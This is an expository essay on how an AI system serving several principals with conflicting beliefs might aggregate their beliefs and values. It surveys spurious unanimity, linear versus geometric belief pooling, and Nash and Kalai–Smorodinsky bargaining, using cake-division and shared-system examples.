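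The table applies both criteria to the examples. The last column weights the parties equally and uses beliefs of 90% for the laboratory and 10% for the health service.

| Choice | Shared beliefs that would justify it to both | No-betting criterion | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour bet, not half split | none | fails | lower under every belief |
| contingent computing time, not even split (research hours worth more after a discovery) | discovery 25% to 50% likely | passes | higher under every belief |
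| original duel, not peace | none | fails | lower under every belief |
| Dietrich's duel, not peace | fearful man over 5/6 likely to win | passes | depends on the belief |

In Dietrich's duel, fighting raises total welfare only if the fearful man's chance of winning is above 80%. The two men's beliefs about that chance range from 15% to 85%, so the criterion gives no answer. In such cases, Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene.

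They call their approach "collective paternalism", which requires the planner to know that somebody's belief is distorted. They focus on people who update badly and set aside those who merely started from different priors. Critch's principals may simply have different priors, since they still disagree after learning everything about each other's beliefs. If neither has made a mistake, the planner has much less reason to overrule them.

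Shared beliefs don't always prevent spurious agreement either, if they are imprecise. Suppose Alice and Bob both find every probability of red from 10% to 90% plausible, and rank one policy at least as high as another only if it does at least as well at all of those probabilities. Neither then ranks the half split at least as high as the bet, Alice because the cake may well be red and Bob because it may well be green. A group that had to follow them in this could not prefer the half split, although the half split has the higher total at every probability in the range. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, two politicians with the same set of beliefs reach a spurious agreement of this sort.

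### A planner or a contract?

Alice and Bob could reply to all of this that they never asked a planner for approval. They are making a contract, and each needs only their own reasons to sign it.

Mongin's argument is compatible with this reply because it separates the Pareto principle, which is about what people prefer, from democratic sovereignty, the principle that what people decide together should be carried out. A group might unanimously elect a president who is nobody's first choice, because everyone votes strategically. The decision is legitimate even though it doesn't reflect a unanimous preference. Mongin thinks spurious unanimity probably causes some trouble for democratic sovereignty, but not enough to call that principle into question. So Alice and Bob's consent could be a good reason for the robot to carry out the bet, without giving anyone else a reason to think the bet is better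 than the half split.

A case in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that consent can matter even when the agreement is spurious. Supporters and opponents of an amendment each believe that more than two thirds of voters are on their side, so everyone favours adopting a two-thirds rule. At least one camp must be wrong, but it would be strange for that camp to say after the vote that it had never really accepted the rule. Bob is in a similar position if the cake turns out to be red.

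Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, asks why society should stop two investors from betting if they know that they simply disagree and no third party is harmed. Duffie also doubts that enforcement agencies could tell bets from trades with other purposes, such as hedging. *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* proves that a regulator who wants to be consistent may have to allow every trade. Suppose the regulator never objects to a trade between people with identical beliefs, to a combination of unrelated trades of that kind, or to a trade by itself after allowing it alongside an unrelated one. Laissez-faire is the only policy that meets all three conditions.

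The no-betting criterion violates the last of these conditions. Suppose Alice and Bob can have either the half split or the colour bet plus a robot that does their laundry, and the robot is worth 10 to each of them. The package passes at any shared probability of red between 1/3 and 2/3, though the bet by itself fails. A planner could accept this inconsistency, but a policy for an AI system is nearly always a package, so a bet can often pass by being combined with something that everybody wants.

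Banning bets may also prevent the principals from agreeing. If the half split is the only joint policy on offer, Alice and Bob will part when each expects 22 from leaving. Suppose leaving means racing for the cake. The winner gets all of it, but so damaged that it is worth only 25, the loser gets nothing, and each is 88% sure of winning. Compared with the race, the colour bet passes the no-betting criterion, because if both thought the colour and the race were even chances, the bet would be worth 15 to each of them and the race 12.5. A planner who banned the bet would drive Alice and Bob into the race, which is also a bet and a more wasteful one. If each could instead get 22 for certain by leaving, the bet would fail the criterion, because under any shared belief at least one of them would do better to leave.

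### Whose cake is it?

The contract reply assumes that the principals are staking what belongs to them. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, shows why this matters with an example in which, as in Critch's model, everyone knows what everyone else believes. Two partners will share the profits of an investment that succeeds only if two independent events both occur, and it is worth making if its chance of success is above 10%. One partner gives the events probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other 10% and 90%. Both put the chance of success at 9% and want to decline. But if they averaged their probabilities for each event, they would get 50% for each and a 25% chance of success.

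Nehring thinks there is a strong case for following their unanimous refusal if the money is their own, which Nehring calls a situation of shared self-interest. A "liberal" defence of the Pareto principle is that people have a right to make their own mistakes, and a "pluralist" defence is that differing from someone else is not in itself a mistake.

Now suppose the two are trustees investing for a child. Their responsibility is shared, and their preferences no longer carry weight of their own. Their judgments matter only as information about what would be good for the child. They have no right to make mistakes with the child's money, so the liberal defence fails. The pluralist defence weakens too, because a joint belief of 25% would belong to the board and would not imply that either trustee ought to hold it personally. Nehring argues that the trustees could therefore be right to make an investment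 that both of them reject. He acknowledges the strange consequence that a sole trustee with either set of beliefs would be right to decline it.

Neither partner in this example profits from the other's error, and both would have reason to decline if they shared a belief of 9%, so the no-betting criterion does not rule out their choice. The criterion only tests for bets, and trustees can make bad decisions without betting. Gilboa and colleagues do share the concern about other people's money, and they find the case for restricting bets particularly compelling for institutions such as retirement funds.

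A childless couple who own a household robot are mostly in Alice and Bob's position, but two states that build a powerful system together are not, because their governments act for citizens who will live with the result and may not share their government's confidence. If the states agree that whichever of them made the better forecast will control the system, each government may expect to win, but the population of one state is certain to lose. The governments' consent shows that both groups of officials thought they were likely to win, but it is much weaker evidence that the agreement is fair to the citizens.

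Other countries have not consented to the agreement. If joint control would protect a third country and sole control by either state would endanger it, the agreement harms that country regardless of which state's forecast was more accurate. Once the third country counts as a party, the agreement is not a Pareto improvement under any shared belief. If only one of the two outcomes would hurt the third country, its own estimate of how likely that outcome is also matters, and the two states may never have asked for it.

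Many systems will combine self-interest and responsibility, a case that Nehring leaves for later work. In the computing agreement, the laboratory is mostly risking its own research time, but the health service is risking its patients' care. If the chance of a discovery is 10%, as the health service estimates, the contingent policy gives patients an average of 74 hours a week, compared with 50 under the even split. If the chance is 50%, halfway between the health service's estimate and the laboratory's 90%, the average is 50 hours, no better than the even split. A manager who is risking patients' time should be able to explain why the laboratory's estimate deserves so little weight, which wouldn't be necessary if only the manager's own time were at risk.

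## Can the group average its beliefs and its values separately?

If a group need not follow its members' agreement when they agree for contradictory reasons, the impossibility theorems lose much of their force, because their proofs depend on such agreements. The group can then have one belief and one utility function without copying those of any one member. The usual method is to average the members' beliefs and, separately, their values.

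### Unanimity where the beliefs agree

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, the paper with the original duel, gives the best-known argument for averaging beliefs and values separately. Gilboa and colleagues call a policy a *lottery* if everyone agrees on the probabilities of the events that decide its outcome. Tossing a fair coin for the cake is a lottery, but the colour bet is not, because Alice and Bob disagree about the colour. The *restricted Pareto* condition requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, so it doesn't apply when the group compares the colour bet with the half split.

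Suppose that the group maximises expected utility, as its members do, and that we can divide events as finely as we like. Restricted Pareto then holds exactly when

$$u_0=\sum_i a_i u_i + c,\qquad p_0=\sum_i b_i p_i,\qquad \sum_i b_i=1.$$

The group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, and its probability for any event is a weighted arithmetic mean of theirs (*linear pooling*). The two sets of weights can differ. For example, the AI laboratory and the health service could agree to give the health service more weight on values and the laboratory more weight on forecasts.

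The result for values is Harsanyi's theorem again, since lotteries have agreed odds. The result for beliefs is more surprising, because a condition about agreed probabilities also constrains the disputed ones. The proof starts with an event that every member thinks is 50% likely. Every member is then indifferent between getting prize A if the event happens and prize B if it doesn't, and getting B if it happens and A if it doesn't. If the group thought the event was 60% likely, it would not be indifferent, which would violate the condition. The group must therefore also think the event is 50% likely.

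Suppose that every member considers two events equally likely but the group does not. Let a fair coin decide whether to bet on the first event or against the second. Every member thinks this bet has a 50% chance of winning but the group does not, and we have just ruled out such a disagreement. The group's probability for an event therefore depends only on the members' probabilities for it, and mixing bets in a similar way shows that the dependence is linear. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) derives the same formula for beliefs from a different premise, that the group should follow one person's preference between two lotteries if everyone else has the same prospects in both.

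The theorem allows negative weights. A group that is 95% sure of a red cake satisfies restricted Pareto with a weight of 106.25% on Alice's belief and −6.25% on Bob's, so Bob's confidence in green counts in favour of red. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, exclude this by requiring the group to follow a unanimous preference between options whenever there are only two possible outcomes and everyone agrees which is better. Suppose Alice and Bob can win a prize they both want, either if the cake is red or with a 92% chance on a wheel. Both would choose the wheel, but a group that is 95% sure of red would choose the cake. The condition therefore requires the group's probability of red to lie between Bob's 10% and Alice's 90%.

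Gilboa and colleagues welcomed their result partly for political reasons. They thought a president who heard that nobody can aggregate everyone's preferences might feel excused from trying to represent the minority.

### The duel after new information

Dietrich objects that a group that pools linearly mishandles new information. Dietrich's version of the duel has three possible states. In the first, the fearful man is stronger and would win. In the second, the reckless man is stronger and would win. In the third, they are equally strong, but the reckless man would win because he has a superior weapon. The men then learn that there is no superior weapon, and each updates by Bayes' rule.

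| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 1, after the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful man | 85% | 5% | 10% | 94% |
| Reckless man | 15% | 15% | 70% | 50% |
| Linear pool | 50% | 10% | 40% | 72% or 83% |
| Geometric pool | 50.4% | 12.2% | 37.4% | 80% |

With equal weights, the linear pool can give two different answers once the men learn that there is no superior weapon. If the group averages their new beliefs, it gives the fearful man a 72% chance of winning. If it applies Bayes' rule to its own old belief, it gets 50/(50 + 10), or 83%. A group with the men's averaged values accepts the duel only above 80%, so the choice of method determines whether they fight. The duel is worth −0.19 to the group by the first calculation and 0.08 by the second. The group could therefore sensibly plan to fight if there turned out to be no superior weapon, and then refuse after learning that there was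 none.

An outsider could also take the group's money. Before the news, the group would pay $83.33 for a ticket that pays $100 if the fearful man is stronger, provided it gets its money back in state 3. After the news, it would sell the ticket for $72.22, losing $11.11. At the start, the outsider also offers a side bet in which the group wins $4 if there is no superior weapon and loses $6 if there is. The group considers this fair because it gives the weapon a probability of 40%. Overall, it loses $7.11 if there is no weapon and $6 if there is.

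The two answers differ because the fearful man thought the news, that there was no superior weapon, was 90% likely, while the reckless man thought it was 30% likely. Updating the old average therefore raises the weight on the fearful man's belief from one half to three quarters, whereas averaging the new beliefs gives it a weight of one half. Dietrich notes that letting the weights depend on the members' current beliefs and values doesn't solve the problem unless one person's belief gets all the weight.

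A group could avoid the problem by recording how well each member predicted past observations. Critch's robot keeps such a record and settles bets by using it to shift the weights on both beliefs and values. A robot that averaged beliefs and values separately would shift only the weights on beliefs. If the cake turned out to be red, it would rely more on Alice's other forecasts, but it would not give her more cake.

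### Pooling that survives an update

*Geometric pooling* multiplies the members' probabilities for each state together, each raised to the power of that member's weight, and rescales the results to add up to one:

$$p_0(s)\propto\prod_i p_i(s)^{b_i},\qquad \sum_i b_i=1.$$

In the duel, the fearful man's odds for state 1 against state 2 are 17 to 1 and the reckless man's are even. With equal weights, the group's odds are the square root of 17, or about 4.1 to 1. Learning that state 3 is false changes none of these odds, so the group arrives at 80% whether it pools first or updates first. (The exact figure is 80.5%, just enough for it to accept the duel.)

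Dietrich proves that this is essentially the only solution. He considers rules that turn any set of individual preferences into group preferences that maximise expected utility, and he imposes three conditions on them. First, when everyone learns something, the group's new preferences must be its old ones updated by Bayes' rule. Second, small changes in the members' preferences must not make the group's preferences jump. Third, if the members have the same beliefs about everything and are all indifferent between two options, the group must be indifferent too (*minimal Pareto*). If there are at least three states, the only rules that meet all three conditions take a weighted sum of utilities and pool beliefs geometrically.

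If everyone learned which state is true, they would have the same beliefs, so Harsanyi's theorem would apply and the group's utility function would have to be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. Learning changes beliefs but not values, so the group must have had the same utility function before.

For beliefs, suppose everyone learns that the true state is either *s* or *t*. This news must not change the group's odds between the two, so those odds can depend only on the members' odds between *s* and *t*. The odds of *s* against *t* times the odds of *t* against *r* must also equal the odds of *s* against *r*, for the group as well as for each member. The only continuous rules that meet both conditions raise each member's odds to a fixed power and multiply the results. The powers must add up to one so that when all members have the same belief, the group has it too.

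The argument needs at least three states. Linear pooling also qualifies when there are only two, such as two possible colours for the cake and no other uncertainty, because news that rules out one colour settles the question. In that case, both methods give Alice and Bob a joint belief of 50% if their weights are equal.

### What an average can hide

Suppose Alice and Bob have lost a key. It is in the kitchen, the garage or the attic, and both start out thinking that the kitchen and the garage are each three times as likely as the attic. Alice then searches the garage and Bob searches the kitchen, each without telling the other, and neither finds it. Alice now gives the kitchen 75% and the attic 25%, and Bob gives the garage 75% and the attic 25%. Both think the key is probably not in the attic, so both would rather send a robot to search the kitchen and the garage than the attic. Restricted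 Pareto requires the group to have the same preference, even though the key must be in the attic, since it is in neither of the rooms they searched.

Mongin and Pivato named this problem *complementary ignorance*, and Pivato and Tchouante give an example with the same structure. The linear pool gives the attic 25%, the same wrong answer. The geometric pool gives it 100%, because a zero from either person eliminates a room. But if Alice had searched the garage carelessly and was wrongly certain that the key wasn't there, her zero would still eliminate the garage. Pivato and Tchouante also point out that anyone who knows the members' beliefs well enough to apply restricted Pareto can already see what each member has ruled out. Alice and Bob could find the key by comparing which rooms they had searched.

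Weaker evidence is harder to combine. Suppose Alice and Bob begin at even odds on the colour, and each finds an independent clue that is four times as likely if the cake is red. Each is then 80% sure of red. The two clues together justify odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, but any average of 80% and 80% is 80%. Geometric pooling with a power of one for each person would give 94%. But Dietrich observes that powers that don't add up to one make a group overrule a belief that everyone holds, which violates even minimal Pareto. If Alice and Bob had seen the same clue, 80% would be right. The formula has the same inputs in both cases, so the principals have to say where their beliefs came from.

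Restricted Pareto can also respect an agreement based on a belief that people share for contradictory reasons. In an example from Dietrich, everyone wants the United Kingdom to stay in the European Union because everyone is nearly sure that leaving would damage the economy. Some believe that the government's advisers predicted damage and were right, while others believe that the advisers denied it and were wrong. Since all of them give damage about the same probability, their preference can pass restricted Pareto's test. Dietrich calls such agreement *indirectly spurious*. Minimal Pareto avoids the problem because it applies only when people share all their beliefs, but hardly any real negotiators do.

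Geometric pooling can therefore overrule agreements that restricted Pareto protects. Suppose a bet pays in state 2 of the duel, and also in state 1 if a fair seven-sided die shows a one. Both men give it a 17.1% chance of paying. Linear pooling also yields 17.1%, whatever the weights, but geometric pooling yields 19.4%. If a wheel offered an 18% chance of the same prize, both men would choose the wheel, but a group using geometric pooling would choose the bet. One defence of the group's choice is that the men agree on 17.1% for different reasons. State 1 contributes 12.1 percentage points to the fearful man's figure and only 2.1 to the reckless man's. Dietrich conjectures that no rule can satisfy both restricted Pareto and Bayes' rule unless one person dictates the group's beliefs.

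### Who lists the states?

Another weakness of geometric pooling is that its result depends on how finely the agreement divides the possible states. Suppose a drafter divides "green" into pale green and dark green. Alice gives them 9% and 1%, and Bob gives them 9% and 81%. Alice's probability for red is still 90%, and Bob's is still 10%. With equal weights, the geometric pool now gives red 62.5%, up from 50%, because Alice and Bob disagree so strongly about dark green that pooling removes much of its probability. The linear pool stays at 50%. Under geometric pooling, a principal who can add distinctions to the list of states can therefore move the group's belief without any new evidence.

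Dietrich replies first that an ideally rational group would always use the finest possible list, so the question would not arise. His second reply is that real people often change their minds about old possibilities when someone points out new ones, which moves the linear pool too. The second reply is fair, but it only shows that both methods can be sensitive to the list. It doesn't make geometric pooling any safer for Alice and Bob if their own beliefs about red have not changed.

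### Fixing the weights, or separating the problems

Neither theorem determines the weights. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) does so for groups of at least three. Its rule takes the plain average of the members' beliefs, rescales each member's utilities to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and adds up the rescaled utilities. Both calculations exclude members who are indifferent among all the outcomes.

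Six axioms lead to this rule. Four are fairly mild: the rule treats everyone alike, small changes in preferences have no abrupt effects, nobody can impose a belief on the group, and the group is indifferent to everything if all its members are. The fifth requires that adding policies that offer no new combination of expected utilities doesn't change how the group ranks the existing ones. The sixth applies when the group is indifferent between two policies and a member who was indifferent to everything comes to prefer one of them. The group should then prefer it too, provided that the member's new belief and the group's old belief assign the same probabilities to the outcomes of each policy. Brandl motivates this proviso with an example much like the colour bet.

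Equal weights make the rule easy to explain, but rescaling makes the rule depend on the list of outcomes. Suppose the list includes a car for Bob, which he values at 300 and Alice values at nothing. His whole cake now counts for 0.1 and his half cake for 0.07, while Alice's count for 1 and 0.67. If the robot can't get a car and has only the cake to give, it will give all of it to Alice instead of splitting it, because Bob would have liked the car more.

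Pivato and Tchouante question whether one theorem should settle both beliefs and values, since the group's beliefs should depend on evidence, while how much each person's interests should count is an ethical question. Their condition for choices with two outcomes constrains only beliefs. For values, they use events whose probabilities even people with very different beliefs almost agree on. Alice and Bob may disagree about tomorrow's temperature, but unless their beliefs are very peculiar, both will think it about 50% likely that its tenth decimal digit is even. If the group must respect unanimous preferences only about bets on later and later digits, its utility function must still be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, but its beliefs can be anything.

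Private information causes much less trouble here, because a good weather forecast gives no information about the tenth decimal digit. It remains a problem for the condition for beliefs. The search for the key has only two outcomes, found and not found, so the group would still have to look in the wrong rooms. But the two results are independent, so negotiators can use the first without the second. They could bargain over the weights on values and leave the joint belief to forecasters they both trust, or to a procedure for sharing evidence.

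### Keeping more than one belief

A group can also keep a set of probabilities instead of choosing one. The stronger of two theorems about such groups lets them give every member weight only if the members' sets overlap. Alice's and Bob's don't, so their group can't give weight to both. *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2014) also proves a weaker theorem. It requires the group to respect unanimity only when the members have the same tastes about the outcomes involved and each prefers the option under every belief they personally find plausible. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, and its set may contain only weighted averages of beliefs that members find plausible. For Alice and Bob, this allows any set of probabilities for red between 10% and 90%. According to *Robust Social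 Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016), the stronger unanimity requirement gives more guidance when a group can satisfy it, but the weaker one always gives at least a little.

The group then needs a way to act when its beliefs disagree about which policy is better. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) notes that the belief-neutral criterion of Brunnermeier and colleagues belongs to this family and leaves some policies unranked because of such disagreements. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) has the group judge each policy by its lowest expected utility over the set of beliefs. Suppose the robot must buy icing before it sees the cake, and both owners value matching icing at 10, white icing at 4 and a mismatch at 0. A robot with the average belief expects 5 from red icing and buys it. A robot that considers every probability from 10% to 90% possible could expect as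 little as 1 from either colour, so it buys white, which is the second choice of both Alice and Bob.

Worst-case reasoning can also produce spurious agreements. Danan and colleagues describe a country that could protect its fish stocks with expensive technology, which would pay off for the fishery only if the sea warms by at least three degrees. The fishing industry and the technology industry agree that the sea could warm by anywhere from two to four degrees. The technology industry wants the contract regardless. The fishing industry wants the protection only because it looks at the worst case, and it would have no reason to want it if a treaty gave it access to a neighbour's safe waters. Danan and colleagues call this *spurious hedging* and avoid it by counting only preferences that hold under every plausible belief.

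Their weaker theorem also lets a group keep Alice's 90% and discard Bob's belief entirely. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* adds a condition that prevents this. If the members have the same tastes about the outcomes and none considers one option at least as good as another, the group must not either. Suppose two politicians agree that a reform is worth adopting only if a favourable event is at least 70% likely. One finds 60% to 80% plausible and the other 20% to 30%, so neither can say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo. A group that kept only 80% would adopt it. To satisfy the condition, the group must keep some weighted average of every pair of beliefs, one from each politician.

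In this example a single group belief of 45% would be enough, because it lies between any belief the first politician finds plausible and any belief the second does. If both instead found everything from 20% to 80% plausible, the group would have to keep both 20% and 80%, because the two politicians could both choose 20% or both choose 80%. So a single belief can't represent two people who share the same uncertainty, even though it can represent two people who disagree.

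*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) applies the same idea to people who are unsure of their own tastes. Everyone agrees on the probabilities, but each person has several utility functions. Every combination of these functions must contribute to some utility function of the group. This could matter for a robot that has learned its owners' values only roughly, because it would not be allowed to keep only the versions that are easiest to reconcile.

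### The price of one belief

None of these methods makes the group choose the colour bet. With equal weights on values, the group prefers the half split whatever it believes about the colour. Alice and Bob therefore each expect 20 instead of 27 under linear pools, geometric pools and sets of beliefs. The loss shrinks as they become less confident. If each were 70% sure of their own colour, they would lose 1 unit each, and at two thirds they would lose nothing.

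Under pooling, the robot can still respond to what it observes. If research hours are worth three times as much after a Nobel-level discovery, a group with equal weights would give research 80 hours in that case instead of 50, which raises the total value from 200 to 260. The group gives up only the contingencies that move resources from one principal to another without making anyone better at using them.

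When the principals have the same values and differ only in belief, they can pool their beliefs linearly without overruling a preference they all share. For example, two hospital managers who both want to save as many patients as possible can pool their forecasts this way. Geometric pooling can overrule a shared preference, as the bet on the duel showed. Overruling one is easier to justify when the principals are trustees for other people, or when the system has to give a regulator a single answer about what it believes.

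When the stakes are the principals' own, the case for pooling is weaker, and insisting on the half split may make them unwilling to cooperate. But once the robot has agreed to cut the cake in half, Alice and Bob could bet their halves against each other before anyone sees the colour. The winner gets the whole cake, and each of them again expects 27. Pooling therefore loses the principals little when they can trade their shares afterwards, but a lot when they can't, as when two states share control of a single powerful system.

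## How do the principals choose among the Pareto-optimal policies?

A robot that gives Alice the whole cake whatever its colour is Pareto-optimal, but Bob would never agree to buy it. Pareto-optimality does not depend on what he could get by himself. Critch therefore lists each side's "best alternative to negotiated agreement" among the things the theory of Pareto-optimal policies still lacks. Bargaining theory starts from these alternatives, which together make up the disagreement point.

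### The largest product of gains

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) looked for a rule that would pick one outcome for any two people who can gain by cooperating. He assumed that both are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. The rule's inputs are the disagreement point and the pairs of expected utilities that the two could reach together.

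Nash's rule has to meet four conditions. It must not choose an outcome if both people could do better. If the situation looks the same from both sides, both must gain the same amount. Changing the scale of one person's utilities must make no difference. And if some options disappear but the chosen one remains, the choice must stay the same, a condition known as *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. (Nash builds the condition about scale into the account of utility instead of listing it with the others.)

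Only one rule meets all four. Write *u* for what each person expects from an agreement and *d* for what each expects without one. Among the outcomes that leave neither person worse off than *d*, the rule chooses the one with the largest product of gains:

$$(u_1-d_1)(u_2-d_2).$$

Suppose Alice and Bob would get no cake without an agreement, so both disagreement utilities are zero. If they both thought red and green equally likely, the half split would score 20 × 20 = 400 and the colour bet would score 15 × 15 = 225, so the robot would split the cake in half and each of them would expect a utility of 20. With their actual beliefs, the bet scores 27 × 27 = 729, compared with 400 for the half split and 522 (29 × 18) for "all to Alice if red, half each if green". The robot therefore carries out the bet, and each of them expects 27.

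The theorem applies unchanged when the principals' beliefs differ. Each principal's expected utility is calculated from that principal's own beliefs, and the robot can still draw lots between policies, which is all the proof requires. A policy is a single point on the graph even if it runs for thousands of steps, so the rule can choose a complete policy at once. Nash also anticipated bargains that leave one person with nothing, since two people may agree to let chance decide who gains. But in Nash's examples involving chance, both people agree on the odds, whereas Alice and Bob each think the odds favour them. Anyone who objects to spurious unanimity will therefore also object to applying the theorem to principals with different beliefs.

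### From gains to weights

The Nash solution doesn't require us to compare Alice's pleasure with Bob's. If we multiply all of Bob's utilities by ten, every product becomes ten times larger, so the same policy still has the largest product. Harsanyi's weighted sum doesn't specify the weights, whereas the Nash solution supplies weights that adjust to the scales the principals use.

To find them, rescale both people's utilities so that each gains exactly 1 at the Nash solution. The largest possible product is then 1. Suppose some other outcome gave them gains of *a* and *b* that added up to more than 2. They could draw lots that gave this outcome a very small chance ε and kept the Nash solution otherwise. The product of their gains would then be about 1 + ε(*a* + *b* − 2), which is more than 1, and that is impossible. So no outcome has rescaled gains that add up to more than 2, and the Nash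 solution maximises their sum as well as their product. On the original scales, it maximises a weighted sum with Pareto weights

$$w^j\propto\frac{1}{u_j-d_j}.$$

Each principal's weight is inversely proportional to that principal's gain.

Nash completes the proof by drawing a large square that contains all the available outcomes, has one side along the line where the gains add up to 2, and is symmetric about the line where the two gains are equal. If every point in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry would require the rule to choose (1, 1). Narrowing the options from the square to the available outcomes removes only points that the rule did not choose, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives, the choice remains (1, 1).

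In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter their belongings without money. Under the solution, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so Jack's utilities get 2.4 times the weight of Bill's. Each item goes to whoever values it more after weighting. Jack's knife is worth 6 to Bill and 2 to Jack. Jack's 2 counts as 4.8 after weighting, so Bill gets the knife. Jack's hat is worth 2 to each of them, so Jack keeps it because his utilities have the higher weight.

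Jack's gain of 5 and Bill's gain of 12 are on unrelated scales, so the larger weight Jack gets for gaining less doesn't mean he is favoured. If we doubled all of Jack's numbers, his gain would be 10 and his relative weight would fall to 1.2, but the same goods would change hands.

The weights depend on the gains, which depend on the policy the principals choose, so the principals can't work out the weights first. They have to find the policy with the largest product of gains and then calculate the weights from it. The robot can start with these weights and shift them as it makes observations. For the colour bet, the gains are equal, so the starting weights are too.

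When beliefs differ, the Nash bargaining solution can make an optimist pay for gains it never receives. Nash points out that if bargainers can pay each other and value money at a roughly constant rate, the solution gives both the same profit in money. Suppose two companies consider sharing a security service. By their own forecasts, one would save $9 million compared with going alone and the other $3 million. If they make one fixed payment and no side bets, the first company pays the second $3 million and each expects to gain $6 million. If the first company was too optimistic and saves only $3 million, the payment cancels out its savings.

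### The axiom that separates two solutions

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different solution by replacing one of Nash's four axioms. They kept efficiency, symmetry and independence of scale, which *Stability, Fairness and random walks* (2017) describes as having "essentially gone unchallenged", but replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with *monotonicity*. This axiom requires that Bob not end up with less if the options change so that he can get at least as much as before for any given utility for Alice, while the most Alice could get stays the same.

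Their solution starts from the largest gain each person could make without pushing the other below the disagreement point. It then picks the best policy that gives both people the same fraction of their largest gain.

To see how the two solutions differ, suppose that the robot at first has no camera, so it can't respond to the colour of the cake. Bob's doctor may also limit him to half a cake. Without an agreement, both still get nothing.

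| Camera | Most Bob may eat | Nash solution (Alice, Bob) | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | whole cake | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |
| no | half | 20, 20 | 22.5, 15 |
| yes | half | 29, 18 | 27.5, 18.3 |
| yes | whole cake | 27, 27 | 27, 27 |

Without a camera, both solutions initially split the cake in half. The doctor's advice then rules out giving Bob the whole cake, which neither solution had chosen. The Nash solution stays the same. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution changes because Alice's maximum utility is still 30 but Bob's is now only 20, so she must get one and a half times as much utility as he does. The robot achieves this with a lottery that gives Alice the whole cake a quarter of the time and otherwise splits it in half. Removing the unused option therefore lowers Bob's expected utility by 5.

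Now suppose the robot gets a camera while Bob is still on his diet. It can follow the policy "all to Alice if red, half each if green", which is worth 29 to Alice and 18 to Bob. Without the camera, Bob could expect at most 2 if Alice was to expect 29, so the camera improves his options. Yet the Nash solution lowers Bob's expected value from 20 to 18, because the new policy offers Alice so much. *Partially monotonic bargaining solutions* (1987) notes that the Nash solution violates monotonicity in general. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution raises Bob's expected value from 15 to 18.3.

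Under the Nash solution, then, Bob has a reason to object to the camera. This matters while the principals are still designing their system, because one of them might block a sensor that would let the robot serve both better. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution avoids that problem but makes the terms depend on options that nobody wants, so the principals may argue about which extreme policies to include. These arguments could be long, because an AI system has an enormous number of possible policies. Monotonicity seems more important while the design is open, and independence of irrelevant alternatives seems more important once the principals have settled it.

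### What each side expects without a deal

So far Alice and Bob have had nothing to fall back on. Suppose instead that Alice expects 25 without an agreement and Bob expects 10. The Nash solution is now a lottery with a 5/9 chance of the colour bet and a 4/9 chance of "all to Alice if red, half each if green". Alice expects 27.9 and Bob expects 23, which is 4 less than before because Alice has the better alternative. Since she gains only 2.9 from the agreement and he gains 13, her starting weight is four and a half times his. As at any boundary between two policies, the agreement must state the lottery's odds as well as the weights. Critch warns that a robot given only the weights might choose a policy that one side would have rejected.

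The value of these alternatives also depends on what each principal believes. Suppose that without an agreement, Alice and Bob would race for the whole cake. They may disagree about who would win. If each is 90% sure of winning, and racing lowers each one's payoff by 5, then each values the race at 0.9 × 30 − 5 = 22, so they refuse the half split but accept the colour bet.

Alice's own estimate of her chances determines what she will sign. She values the race at 22, so Bob has to offer her more than that, even if he thinks her confidence is absurd. By his estimate, she has a 10% chance of winning, so the race is worth −2 to her and she should welcome half a cake.

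If each is 95% sure of winning and the race wastes nothing, each values it at 28.5. Both would accept an agreement only if each valued it at least that much, which requires a total of at least 57. No policy for the cake has a total above 54, which the colour bet reaches, so no deal is possible even though one of them is certain to lose the race.

Disagreeing about the colour helps Alice and Bob reach a deal, because it lets each expect 27 from one cake, but disagreeing about the race makes a deal harder, because each demands more than the other thinks reasonable. They reach a deal when the gain from betting on the colour is large enough to cover these excess demands. If they agreed that red and green were equally likely but each still expected 22 from the race, no policy would satisfy both.

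### Mutual optimism

Students of war call this second disagreement *mutual optimism*. Both sides prefer to fight because both expect to do well. The political scientist James Fearon examined the idea in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He begins by observing that war is costly, so two states that agree about the odds should always be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. Likewise, if Alice and Bob agreed on her chance of winning the race, the robot could hold a lottery for the cake with the same odds, and each would save 5.

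Disagreement about the odds can remove every such settlement. Let two states divide a prize that is worth 1 to each. State *i* thinks its chance of winning a war is *p<sub>i</sub>* and expects the war to cost it *c<sub>i</sub>*, so it will not accept a share smaller than *p<sub>i</sub>* − *c<sub>i</sub>*. Both demands fit into one prize only if

$$p_1+p_2\le 1+c_1+c_2.$$

If the states agree on the odds, their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 1, and the condition always holds. If they disagree, it holds as long as the sum exceeds 1 by no more than their combined cost of fighting. According to Fearon, before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. These estimates add up to about 1.5.

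Fearon doubts that mutual optimism explains much by itself. If two rational governments disagree about who would win, one of them presumably knows something the other doesn't, and sharing it could let both avoid a war. Fearon's main explanation for why they don't share it is that each side has an incentive to bluff about its strength. This account assumes that people with the same information would agree. Critch's principals already know one another's beliefs and still disagree, so better communication would not help them. They need a joint policy that offers each of them more, or a race that is worse for them.

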